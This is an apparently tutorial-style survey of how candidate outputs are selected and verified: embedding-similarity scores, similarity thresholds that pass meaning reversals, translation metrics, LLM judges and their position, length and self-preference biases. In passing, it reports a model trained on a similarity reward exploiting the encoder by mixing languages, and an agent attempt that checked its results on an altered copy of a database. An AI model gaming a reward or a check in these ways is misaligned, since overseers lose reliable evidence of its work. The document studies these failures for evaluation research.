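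The correct answer can still lose when it appears twice. If two wrong answers are at 0 and 10 degrees and both copies of the correct answer are at 90, the wrong answer at 10 degrees has an average similarity of 0.58 to all four candidates, itself included, against 0.54 for the correct answer. Majority voting would choose the correct answer here if the two wrong answers are worded differently, since the correct one has two votes. With a third copy, the correct answer wins under both methods. But if the search removes duplicates before it measures agreement, the three copies count as one and the correct answer loses again.

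### The Radial Consensus Score

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, embed only the final answer from each solution. They call a candidate's distance to the mean vector its Radial Consensus Score (RCS) and submit the candidate with the lowest score. They tested it on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and GPQA, simple arithmetic, GSM8K word problems and formal logic. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks with ten candidates per question.

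| Generator | Greedy decoding | Majority voting | RCS | Best possible selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.8% | 51.6% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 78.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 58.3% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.8% | 52.0% | 59.1% | 81.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 80.9% |

RCS beat majority voting for all five models, by 2 to 7 percentage points. However, greedy decoding, which writes a single answer by always taking the most probable next word or word fragment, beat RCS for three of the models with a tenth of the generation compute. RCS also fell at least 16 points short of coverage, which equals the accuracy of the best possible selection.

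The comparison with greedy decoding may be unfair to RCS, because the ten-candidate samples look unusually poor. Nguyen and colleagues drew separate samples for each number of candidates. On GSM8K with Gemma2-9B, majority voting scored 88.8% with five candidates, 72.9% with ten and 91.7% with twenty. Extra votes are unlikely to cause such a drop, so something else probably differed between the samples. With twenty candidates, RCS averaged between 64% and 70% and beat greedy decoding for every model, but its lead over majority voting shrank to between 1 and 4 points.

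Most of that remaining lead came from GPQA, where the same answer can take many forms. With twenty candidates from Llama3.1-8B, RCS scored 36.0% on GPQA and majority voting scored 18.9%. On GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, the two methods were within 1.5 points for every model. The GPQA result is less reliable than the GSM8K result because GPQA and SciQ answers were counted as correct if they shared enough words with the reference.

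One GPQA question shows where the gain comes from. The correct answer, γB, appeared in six of ten candidates, but in six different forms, such as "gamma*B" and "\gamma B." followed by other text. Majority voting compared the exact strings and found a ten-way tie, while RCS picked one of the six. Better answer extraction and normalisation would have helped majority voting too. Two of the other candidates gave 2μB/ħ, which the grading counted as wrong, although it equals γB if μ is the particle's magnetic moment. Embeddings can group different spellings of one formula, but they are unreliable for judging whether two different formulas are equal.

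Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the candidates form two equally tight groups, the mean vector is closer to the correct group only when that group contains more than half of the candidates. Giving more weight to candidates to which the generator assigns higher probability can lead to a correct choice even when most candidates are wrong. For Llama3.2-3B, this weighting raised average accuracy from 56.7% to 60.2%, above greedy decoding, but it requires access to the generator's probabilities.

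A method that embedded whole solutions worked much less well, scoring below majority voting on average for all five models. Solutions to the same problem share so much text that their vectors are nearly the same, even when their final answers differ.

Small score differences between versions of RCS mean little. One version picks the candidate with the smallest total squared distance to the others. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so this version should always pick the same candidate as the one that uses distance to the mean. But their reported averages differ by up to 1.4 points, which suggests that the code doesn't match the formulas somewhere.

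### Same wording, opposite meaning

A verifier that accepts or rejects a text by its similarity to another needs a threshold that separates texts with the same meaning from texts with different meanings. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether the thresholds in common software do this. For example, an answer grader in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building language-model applications, by default accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least 0.8.

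Reversing an instruction often takes only one word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all of them. If a test contains only one-word reversals and full restatements, a low score could reflect either a change of meaning or a change of wording. Frias separated the two by creating four versions of each instruction. These invented sentences show the design for the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness":

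| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness | If someone's chest feels tight, do not give them the trial medicine |
| Opposite meaning | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | If someone's chest feels tight, give them the trial medicine |

Comparing the two rows within one column shows how well an encoder distinguishes meanings when the amount of rewording is similar. Frias measured this with AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen version with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen one with the opposite meaning. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every opposite version scores higher.

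Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, giving 18 tests. When reworded versions were compared with one-word reversals, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 tests and at most 0.04 in the rest. Within the columns, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to about 0.82. The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, reached 0.79 to 0.90 at distinguishing paraphrases from complete reversals with equally similar wording. Some encoders therefore capture the difference in meaning, but wording affects the score much more.

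This makes it hard to set one threshold for all texts, because the best threshold depends on how much the wording has changed. Frias tried five thresholds from existing software and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of same-meaning texts accepted and the share of opposite-meaning texts rejected. Random guessing scores 0.5, and no combination of encoder, threshold and task exceeded 0.70.

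Frias also audited a deployed system meant to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction. It missed all 56 edits that did so. The alarm required a similarity below 0.60 between the two versions, but every edit scored above 0.83. For example, an edit that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, much the same range as the harmful edits. Even a threshold chosen using the test data gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.57. The scores were least useful for edits that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should".

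The LlamaIndex grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by at most 17.5 percentage points. A verifier with the best of both figures would accept 60% of correct answers and 42.5% of wrong ones. If 20% of candidates were correct, its precision would be 26%, so even an unlimited search would do little better than submitting a random candidate. Real candidates may be easier to grade than these deliberately difficult texts, but the thresholds need testing before use.

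Removing near-duplicates carries a similar risk. The LangChain toolkit has a filter that by default treats texts with a similarity of 0.95 or more as redundant. The filter can drop a text that contradicts the one it keeps. In Frias's tests, this happened between 20% and 90% of the time, depending on the encoder. In a search, the filter could delete the only correct candidate if it differs from a wrong one by just a word or a minus sign. Removing only exact copies avoids this. When the candidates are programs, a search can compare their outputs instead.

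Frias tried to fix the alarm by also measuring how many words the two texts share. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one set of texts but fell to 0.53 on a separately written set. Switching to a stronger encoder didn't help either.

The samples are small. The four-version test used ten pairs per cell and task, 80 in total, all labeled by one annotator. The 95% confidence interval for the highest AUROC, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. The texts were mostly short software and clinical instructions from a single project, and Frias examined only one system in use. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but none of the 56 edits was caught. If those edits were a random sample, a true detection rate above about 5% would be improbable.

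*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) used a much larger sample but a less careful design. In 99.6% of 8,327 cases, a small encoder placed a near-copy with one wrong fact closer to the original than it placed a faithful rewrite. The rewrites averaged 574 words, compared with 116 for the originals and near-copies, so the test doesn't separate meaning from wording or length. Training the encoder on similar examples raised the share of correct choices from 0.4% to 29.4% but made the embeddings less useful for other purposes. When a classifier used them to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, its accuracy fell from 71% to 53%.

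### Wrong numbers in translations

Learned similarity measures can have the same weakness, and search makes it worse by selecting the candidates that benefit from it. Amrhein and Sennrich studied COMET, a measure of translation quality that encodes the source text, the candidate and a reference translation as vectors, then predicts the quality score a person would give. For each German or English sentence, they sampled 100 translations into the other language and used minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose one.

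In one case, the source sentence said that a musician had left a band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980. Translations chosen with one version of COMET had 7.2% of numbers wrong, and those chosen with another had 16.6% wrong. The figures were 4.4% with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, older measures that count matching words or characters. Choosing with COMET also produced more translations with misspelled or altered names.

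To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich altered correct translations and measured how far the COMET score fell. Changing a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, while the same kind of change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. A translation with the wrong year could therefore outscore a correct one by being slightly better in some other respect.

Retraining COMET on about 61,000 additional examples with altered numbers or names and lower ratings helped only partly. For translation into English, agreement between the numbers in the source and the translation rose from 90.3 to 92.7 out of 100. Ordinary decoding, which looks for the most probable translation, scored 95.9.

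A later fix was to combine several measures. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro. They ranked the translations by each measure and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters then assessed the choices for 400 texts in each of six language pairs. Choosing by a single learned measure was generally no better than greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse. The best combination was significantly better overall.

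Combining measures helps when they make different mistakes. For a Chinese sentence meaning that a seller had not yet shipped an item, two measures favoured a mistranslation saying that the item was out of stock. Two others gave it low scores, and the combined methods did not select it.

Measures can also share biases, so it is risky to use one to grade a search guided by another. Kovacs and colleagues found that scores from learned measures often improved when human ratings did not, even when a different measure had chosen the translations. Only one person rated each translation, so the individual ratings are less certain than the overall pattern.

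### Similarity as a training reward

Training a generator to raise its similarity score can teach it to exploit the encoder's weaknesses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used similarity to a reference answer as a reward to train Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines, in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. The similarity reward was zero below a threshold and rose to its maximum when the embeddings of the output and the reference matched.

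With similarity as the main reward, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The encoder had learned to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in either language, so mixed text could still score well. Zhang and colleagues addressed this exploitable error with a simple rule that rewarded outputs for keeping to one script.

They compared the similarity-trained model with one trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the reference answers. An LLM judge preferred the fine-tuned model's translations in 59.2% of comparisons and the similarity-trained model's in 33.5%. For headlines, it preferred the similarity-trained model by 51.2% to 35.1%. The reward may suit headlines better because there are many good ways to write one. The similarity-trained model also kept more of its ability in Chinese after learning to translate, scoring 47.0 on a reading test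 compared with 41.8 for the fine-tuned model.

The fine-tuned model scored higher in both tasks even on similarity, by 0.83 to 0.72 in translation and 0.65 to 0.64 for headlines. Similarity can work as a reward, but in this study learning from good examples worked better when those were available.

### When similarity is a usable signal

Similarity works best when good and bad candidates differ greatly, such as when the goal is to discard off-topic answers. It can also improve on majority voting for short answers with many possible wordings, as long as correct answers are common among the candidates.

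Grading complete solutions is much harder. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer compared similarity with human scores for 992 handwritten solutions to thermodynamics problems, using nine embedding methods and five ways of transcribing the handwriting. Solutions with similar embeddings tended to have similar scores, but the relationship was modest. Two students can earn full marks with different methods, and a wrong sign can lower a score without noticeably changing the embedding. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer conclude that embeddings can help organise solutions for a human grader but can't replace the grader.

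Similarity should be combined with another check when correctness depends on one word, number, name or sign. A rule can compare numbers and units directly, and an LLM judge can read both texts together and look for contradictions.

Anyone who still wants to use a similarity threshold should first test it on pairs that keep the wording but change the meaning, and on pairs that change the wording but keep the meaning. Frias recommends including pairs written by people who did not build the system. A threshold that catches all of ten random meaning reversals could still plausibly miss a quarter of them in use. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 random reversals without a miss.

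## Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge reads the task together with the candidate and writes a verdict, a score or a preference. It can detect a single changed word that embeddings often miss, such as "administer" in place of "withhold" in a drug instruction. Its accuracy depends on the model and on how the developer sets up the question.

### Choices in designing a judge

A judge can score candidates one at a time or compare them in pairs. Comparing every pair of 20 candidates takes 190 calls instead of 20, but it often distinguishes candidates better. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five judges assessed 403 pairs of responses for how appropriately they used a user's history. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the right response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they saw both responses together, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time.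 Breaking ties at random would have raised separate scoring to about 81%, so ties explain most of the difference.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports a similar advantage when judges rank whole AI systems. Even with unlimited test questions, one judge's separate scores could reach a reliability of only 0.60 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, while comparisons in both orders could reach 0.99.

Irrelevant features sway a judge more when it compares two answers than when it scores each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding features that appeal to judges without improving the answer reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of separate scores. Separate scoring may therefore be safer when the generator can learn what the judge rewards, as in training or a long revision loop.

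A judge's task is easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers match. Without one, judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

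The developer can ask the judge for one overall verdict or a verdict on each of several criteria. *LLM-as-an-Improver* fixes the criteria before the judge sees any candidate, and lets the judge mark each criterion as satisfied, violated or unknown. It then multiplies the scores for the required criteria, so failing one counts heavily. A candidate scoring 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3 gets 0.29, while one scoring 0.9 on all three gets 0.73. Averaging would give 0.76 and 0.90, so the first candidate's failure would lower its score much less.

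Some prompts ask only for a score, such as one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) that requests a whole number from 0 to 100. Others, such as one in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), ask for a short comparison and then a rating from 1 to 9 for each response. Written reasoning takes more computation and doesn't always help. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the successful one of two attempts at a task 74.7% of the time, and 80.1% when it also received an analysis by the stronger GPT-5.5. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), when nine models were asked to reason before deciding how two sentences were related, the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

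The judge can be a general model prompted for the task or a model trained to judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* compared the two on 500 pairs of robot videos, where the task was to say which robot had made more progress. Two specially trained models were right on 78.8% and 81.4% of pairs, while a general model giving whole-number scores was right on 70.8%. Calculating the general model's scores from its token probabilities raised its accuracy to 81.5%, and averaging eight such scores raised it to 87.4%.

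### Reading a score from token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. An ordinary judge writes one number as its score and discards the other probabilities. The alternative is to calculate an expected score from the probabilities of all possible scores.

Suppose a judge scores two versions of the interval function on a scale of 1 to 5. Version A is correct, and version C mishandles an interval that lies inside another.

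| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most probable score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 5 | 4.70 |
| Version C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 5 | 4.45 |

The expected score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. For version A this is 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.70 = 4.70, and for version C it is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.55 = 4.45. The most probable score is 5 for both versions, but version A has the higher expected score. Expected scores are useful for ranking, but a score of 4.70 out of 5 doesn't mean the program has a 94% chance of being correct.

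*LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses this calculation with up to 20 score levels. It averages over C criteria and K repeated assessments:

score = (1/(C × K)) × Σ p(v) × v,

where the sum runs over every score level v in every assessment on every criterion. The scale uses letters, because a number such as 17 may take more than one token.

Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, so *LLM-as-a-Verifier* had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities are available. Gemini reached 80.1% this way. GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores put the successful attempt first in 74.9% of pairs and tied in 10.9%, with ties counted as failures. Breaking those ties at random would have brought GPT-5.5 to about 80.4%, so the expected score did no better than that in this test.

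It did do better in one case where two attempts to speed up a database query looked almost equally good. The failed attempt had checked its results on an altered copy of the database. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* repeated the judgement 100 times with each kind of score.

| Score | Right attempt first | Tie | Wrong attempt first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
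| Expected, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have put the right attempt first about 56 times, so the probabilities held information that the whole-number score lost.

### Finer scores, repeated assessment and separate criteria

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* measured the effect of each improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Each pair contained a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, so random guessing would be right half the time.

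| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 assessment to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to the average of three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs showed no signs of failure. Repeating the assessment averages out random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, so later repetitions helped less.

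*LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduces the number of comparisons by running a tournament instead of comparing every pair of candidates. It first arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, so that each appears once first and once second in the prompt. It then compares all the candidates with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and a top three, this takes at most 74 comparisons instead of 190.

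The resulting searches solved more tasks than single attempts did:

| Benchmark | Average single attempt | Judge's choice | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, five attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

An earlier post by Kwok, Li and colleagues (April 2026) gives slightly different figures for the same method. The judge's pairwise accuracy was 78.9%, and success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 86.4%. The attempts in that test came from Claude Opus 4.6, while those in the table came from GPT-5.5.

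These gains are modest. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the rise from 83.1% to 86.5% is only about three tasks, fewer than the number of tasks known to have defects. On SWE-bench Verified, the three attempts came from three different models, and choosing among them with the judge gained only 1.4 points over always using the best model, which solved 76.8% of tasks.

A test with weaker attempts gives stronger evidence. With 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time, and comparing every pair of attempts raised the success rate to 67.4%. An alternative tournament method achieved most of that gain, reaching 64.6% with about a tenth as many comparisons.

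*LLM-as-an-Improver* independently tests the selection method on eight benchmarks with two models. Each model judged its own candidates, which risks self-preference. Selection beat submitting the first candidate in 11 of the 16 cases, made no difference in two and did worse in three. With Gemma 4 31B, it raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 83.2% to 87.6%. On MATH-500, accuracy was already 98.6%, which left very little room for improvement, and selection lowered it to 98.4%.

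### Wrong answers that judges accept

Language models that judge mathematics tend to accept too many answers, and some accept empty ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model checking MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

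In data that Iyengar analysed, eight judges accepted an average of 93% of correct MATH-500 answers, but also 51% of wrong ones. On a problem with a 20% solve rate, those rates would cap precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, at 31%.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a trained reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that errs in the opposite direction. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were deliberately corrupted solutions, which may be easier to recognise than a generator's natural mistakes.

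The same judge can be useful with one generator and almost useless with another. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge mathematics solutions without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if the judge accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B.

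Zhou and colleagues examined the solutions to find the cause. Solutions from weak generators often contain contradictions or other visible errors. A stronger generator that misses a case early tends to reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution still looks sound. When another model searched the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

Models that solve more problems are generally better judges, but on hard mathematics problems their balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the generator was strong.

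Judging helped weaker generators more. On 181 fairly easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, so current judges may have lower error rates, but the main patterns also held for reasoning models and the larger Qwen3-235B.

### Order and length

A judge comparing two candidates may favour whichever comes first or second. The usual test presents each pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges this way, on 1,200 pairs of summaries each. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that chose at random would reverse half of its verdicts, so a high reversal rate can reflect guessing as well as a preference for one position.

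Counting which position wins helps to distinguish position bias from random inconsistency. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. In both orders, it chose whichever summary came second for 794 of those pairs and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 affected pairs, and it favoured the second position in 68 and the first in 38.

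The position a judge favours can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions.

Stronger models show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges it tested. The bias can still be a problem in search, because candidates from one generator are often close in quality, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

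LLM judges can favour the first response even when the prompt tells them to ignore the order. Kohli found this in all nine judges tested on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. A better method is to ask in both orders and average the scores, or to treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. Even when the judge scores each response separately, the order of the score options or criteria in the prompt can affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy that rotates them so that each appears equally often in each position.

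Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer may also be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from completeness with two tests. One compared an answer with an expanded version that was no better, and the other compared a complete answer with a truncated one. Three of the four judges clearly favoured the expanded answers, scoring 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. The fourth, a Claude model, slightly favoured the shorter originals, scoring −0.12. All four preferred the complete answer to the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they could detect missing content.

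Unlike position bias, length bias remains common in recent models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of the 2026 LLM judges it tested. Swapping the order of the candidates doesn't correct it, because their lengths stay the same.

### When more judge calls help

Taking a majority vote makes the verdict that most judges already favour more likely. If a quarter of judges would accept a particular wrong answer, a majority vote of nine randomly chosen judges lowers its chance of acceptance from 25% to 5%. If three quarters would accept it, the vote raises that chance from 75% to 95%.

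Extra calls can also raise the acceptance of correct answers, so what matters is which kind of acceptance grows more. Let t₁ and f₁ be the true and false positive rates with one call, and t_k and f_k the rates with a majority of k calls. For a given problem, the precision ceiling rises only when t/f does, so Iyengar concludes that extra calls raise it only if

f_k/f₁ < t_k/t₁.

For the ceiling to rise, the false positive rate must grow by a smaller factor than the true positive rate. Suppose extra calls raise the true positive rate from 60% to 80%, a factor of 1.33. The ceiling rises if the false positive rate goes from 10% to 12%, a factor of 1.2, but falls if it goes to 15%, a factor of 1.5.

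Iyengar tested this on the eight judges' verdicts, which were released with Weaver. Each call went to one of the eight judges at random, and the table compares a majority vote of nine calls with a single call.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Multiplied by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
| Effect on individual problems | Ceiling fell on 61% | Ceiling rose on 86% |
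| Average precision ceiling | Unchanged at about 72% | Rose from 57% to 64% |
| Change in search success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote was more likely to accept them than a single judge was. On GPQA, fewer wrong answers were accepted by a majority, and voting gained 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grew because the ceiling matters more in a larger search.

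A judge call may also use computation that could have produced another candidate. Iyengar treated each call as using the same computation as one candidate and searched for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between the two. Always making nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best division on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always making one call scored 0.1 points below it on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below it on GPQA.

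### How many votes nine judges are worth

Kohli tested whether using judges from different companies avoids shared errors, with nine models from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 examples, the label chosen by a majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

The correlation between two judges' errors is 1 if they always err on the same examples and 0 if their errors are unrelated. It averaged 0.391 across all pairs of judges. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey sampling:

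effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

Unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The nine judges agreed on 319 examples and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

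The full panel also scored only slightly higher than its best judge on the main set (72.0% against 71.8%), and it scored lower on two similar sets (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Choosing the best judge requires examples with known answers, but even using such answers to weight the panel's votes gained almost nothing.

Choosing one judge from each family didn't help. The effective number of votes fell to 1.93, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors, even though they come from different companies. Kohli suggests that the best judges in each family tend to fail on the same hard examples.

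Some of these examples are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the human majority isn't always mistaken. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on examples where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and to 1.99 on RewardBench. These results are compatible with the gain on GPQA because Iyengar compared nine calls with one call to a random judge, which even two independent votes can improve on, whereas Kohli compared the panel with its best member.

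### When a judge overrules a majority

A search can also let a judge overrule a majority vote among the candidates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this on disaster-response plans in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026). Each plan connected some of 26 tools, for example by passing satellite images to a flood-mapping tool. A plan counted as correct if it matched one that experts had validated.

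GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B produced candidate plans for 183 tasks, using several search methods. On 18 to 34 tasks in each run, the candidates included a correct plan but majority voting chose another. Chen and colleagues examined 60 of these failures and found that 57 of the chosen plans used a wrong tool or passed information incorrectly. The other three differed from the correct plan only in the order of independent steps.

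The correct plan often came second or third in the vote, so a judge could improve on the majority choice. Chen and colleagues gave a judge the three most popular plans and the tools' specifications, but accuracy fell in eight of nine runs. The judge found the correct plan in 90 of the 181 cases where the majority was wrong but one of the three plans was correct, compared with about 66 expected from random choice. However, it also overturned 175 correct majority choices.

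The majority's choice was right in 1,141 of 1,647 cases across the nine runs, and only 181 of its errors were repairable, so the judge had many more chances to do harm than good. It overturned at least 15% of the correct choices, and correcting half of the repairable errors could not make up for that. The judge also seemed to favour longer plans. Its choice had more steps than the majority's in 52.6% of its harmful changes, but in only 27.8% of its successful repairs.

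GPT-4o with a general prompt was also unreliable. Depending on the run, it produced anywhere from 6 more correct choices to 22 fewer. It received only some of the candidates, so the test may understate what it can do.

Chen and colleagues then let the judge with the tool specifications overrule the majority only when the vote was close. This avoided most of the damage, but even the best limit on the vote margin added only four correct choices across the nine runs, which could easily be chance. When they chose the limit for each run using the other runs, as a developer would have to, the method made one fewer correct choice than majority voting alone.

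## When a model judges its own outputs

Using a model to judge its own outputs carries three risks. The judge may favour text in its own style. It may miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make. And when the model revises its work over several rounds, its scores may rise while the work gets no better. A precaution against one risk may not reduce another. For example, hiding an answer's author can't help the judge detect an error it lacks the knowledge to recognise.

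A judge's preference for its own style may matter less in search than in other uses of LLM judges. In best-of-N, one generator usually writes all the candidates, so a judge that adds a fixed bonus to its own writing still ranks them in the same order. The bonus does harm when the candidates come from several models, or when the judge accepts or rejects each candidate by a score threshold and the bonus raises wrong ones above it.

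### Style and familiarity

An early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by having Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles. They showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

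All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. When two models judge the same pair of summaries, one written by each, and agree, the probabilities they give to their own summaries add up to 1. Here the sums were above 1, so each model gave its own summary a higher probability than the other model did.

Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the models reached over 90% accuracy with only 500 examples. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. In a simpler experiment, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own. Swapping made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama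 2 on either one.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that judges prefer their own answers because they favour familiar text, which doesn't require them to recognise the answers as their own. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive token easy to predict. A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model.

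In a study of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, most of the six open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the effect was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. This bias can change the ranking in best-of-N, because some of a generator's candidates are more typical of it than others. A correct but unusual candidate could lose to a wrong one that reads more like the generator's normal output.

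Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference bias in eight models and found the largest in GPT-4. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94%). When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 (42%). They define bias as the difference between these two rates, which is 52 percentage points for GPT-4. They could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities.

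This doesn't show why GPT-4 chose its own answer in the other 160 cases. It may have favoured familiar wording or missed whatever people disliked. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list. Neither choice is clearly wrong, so preferences alone can't show whether GPT-4 was biased towards its own answer or just had different taste.

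### How much self-preference is deserved

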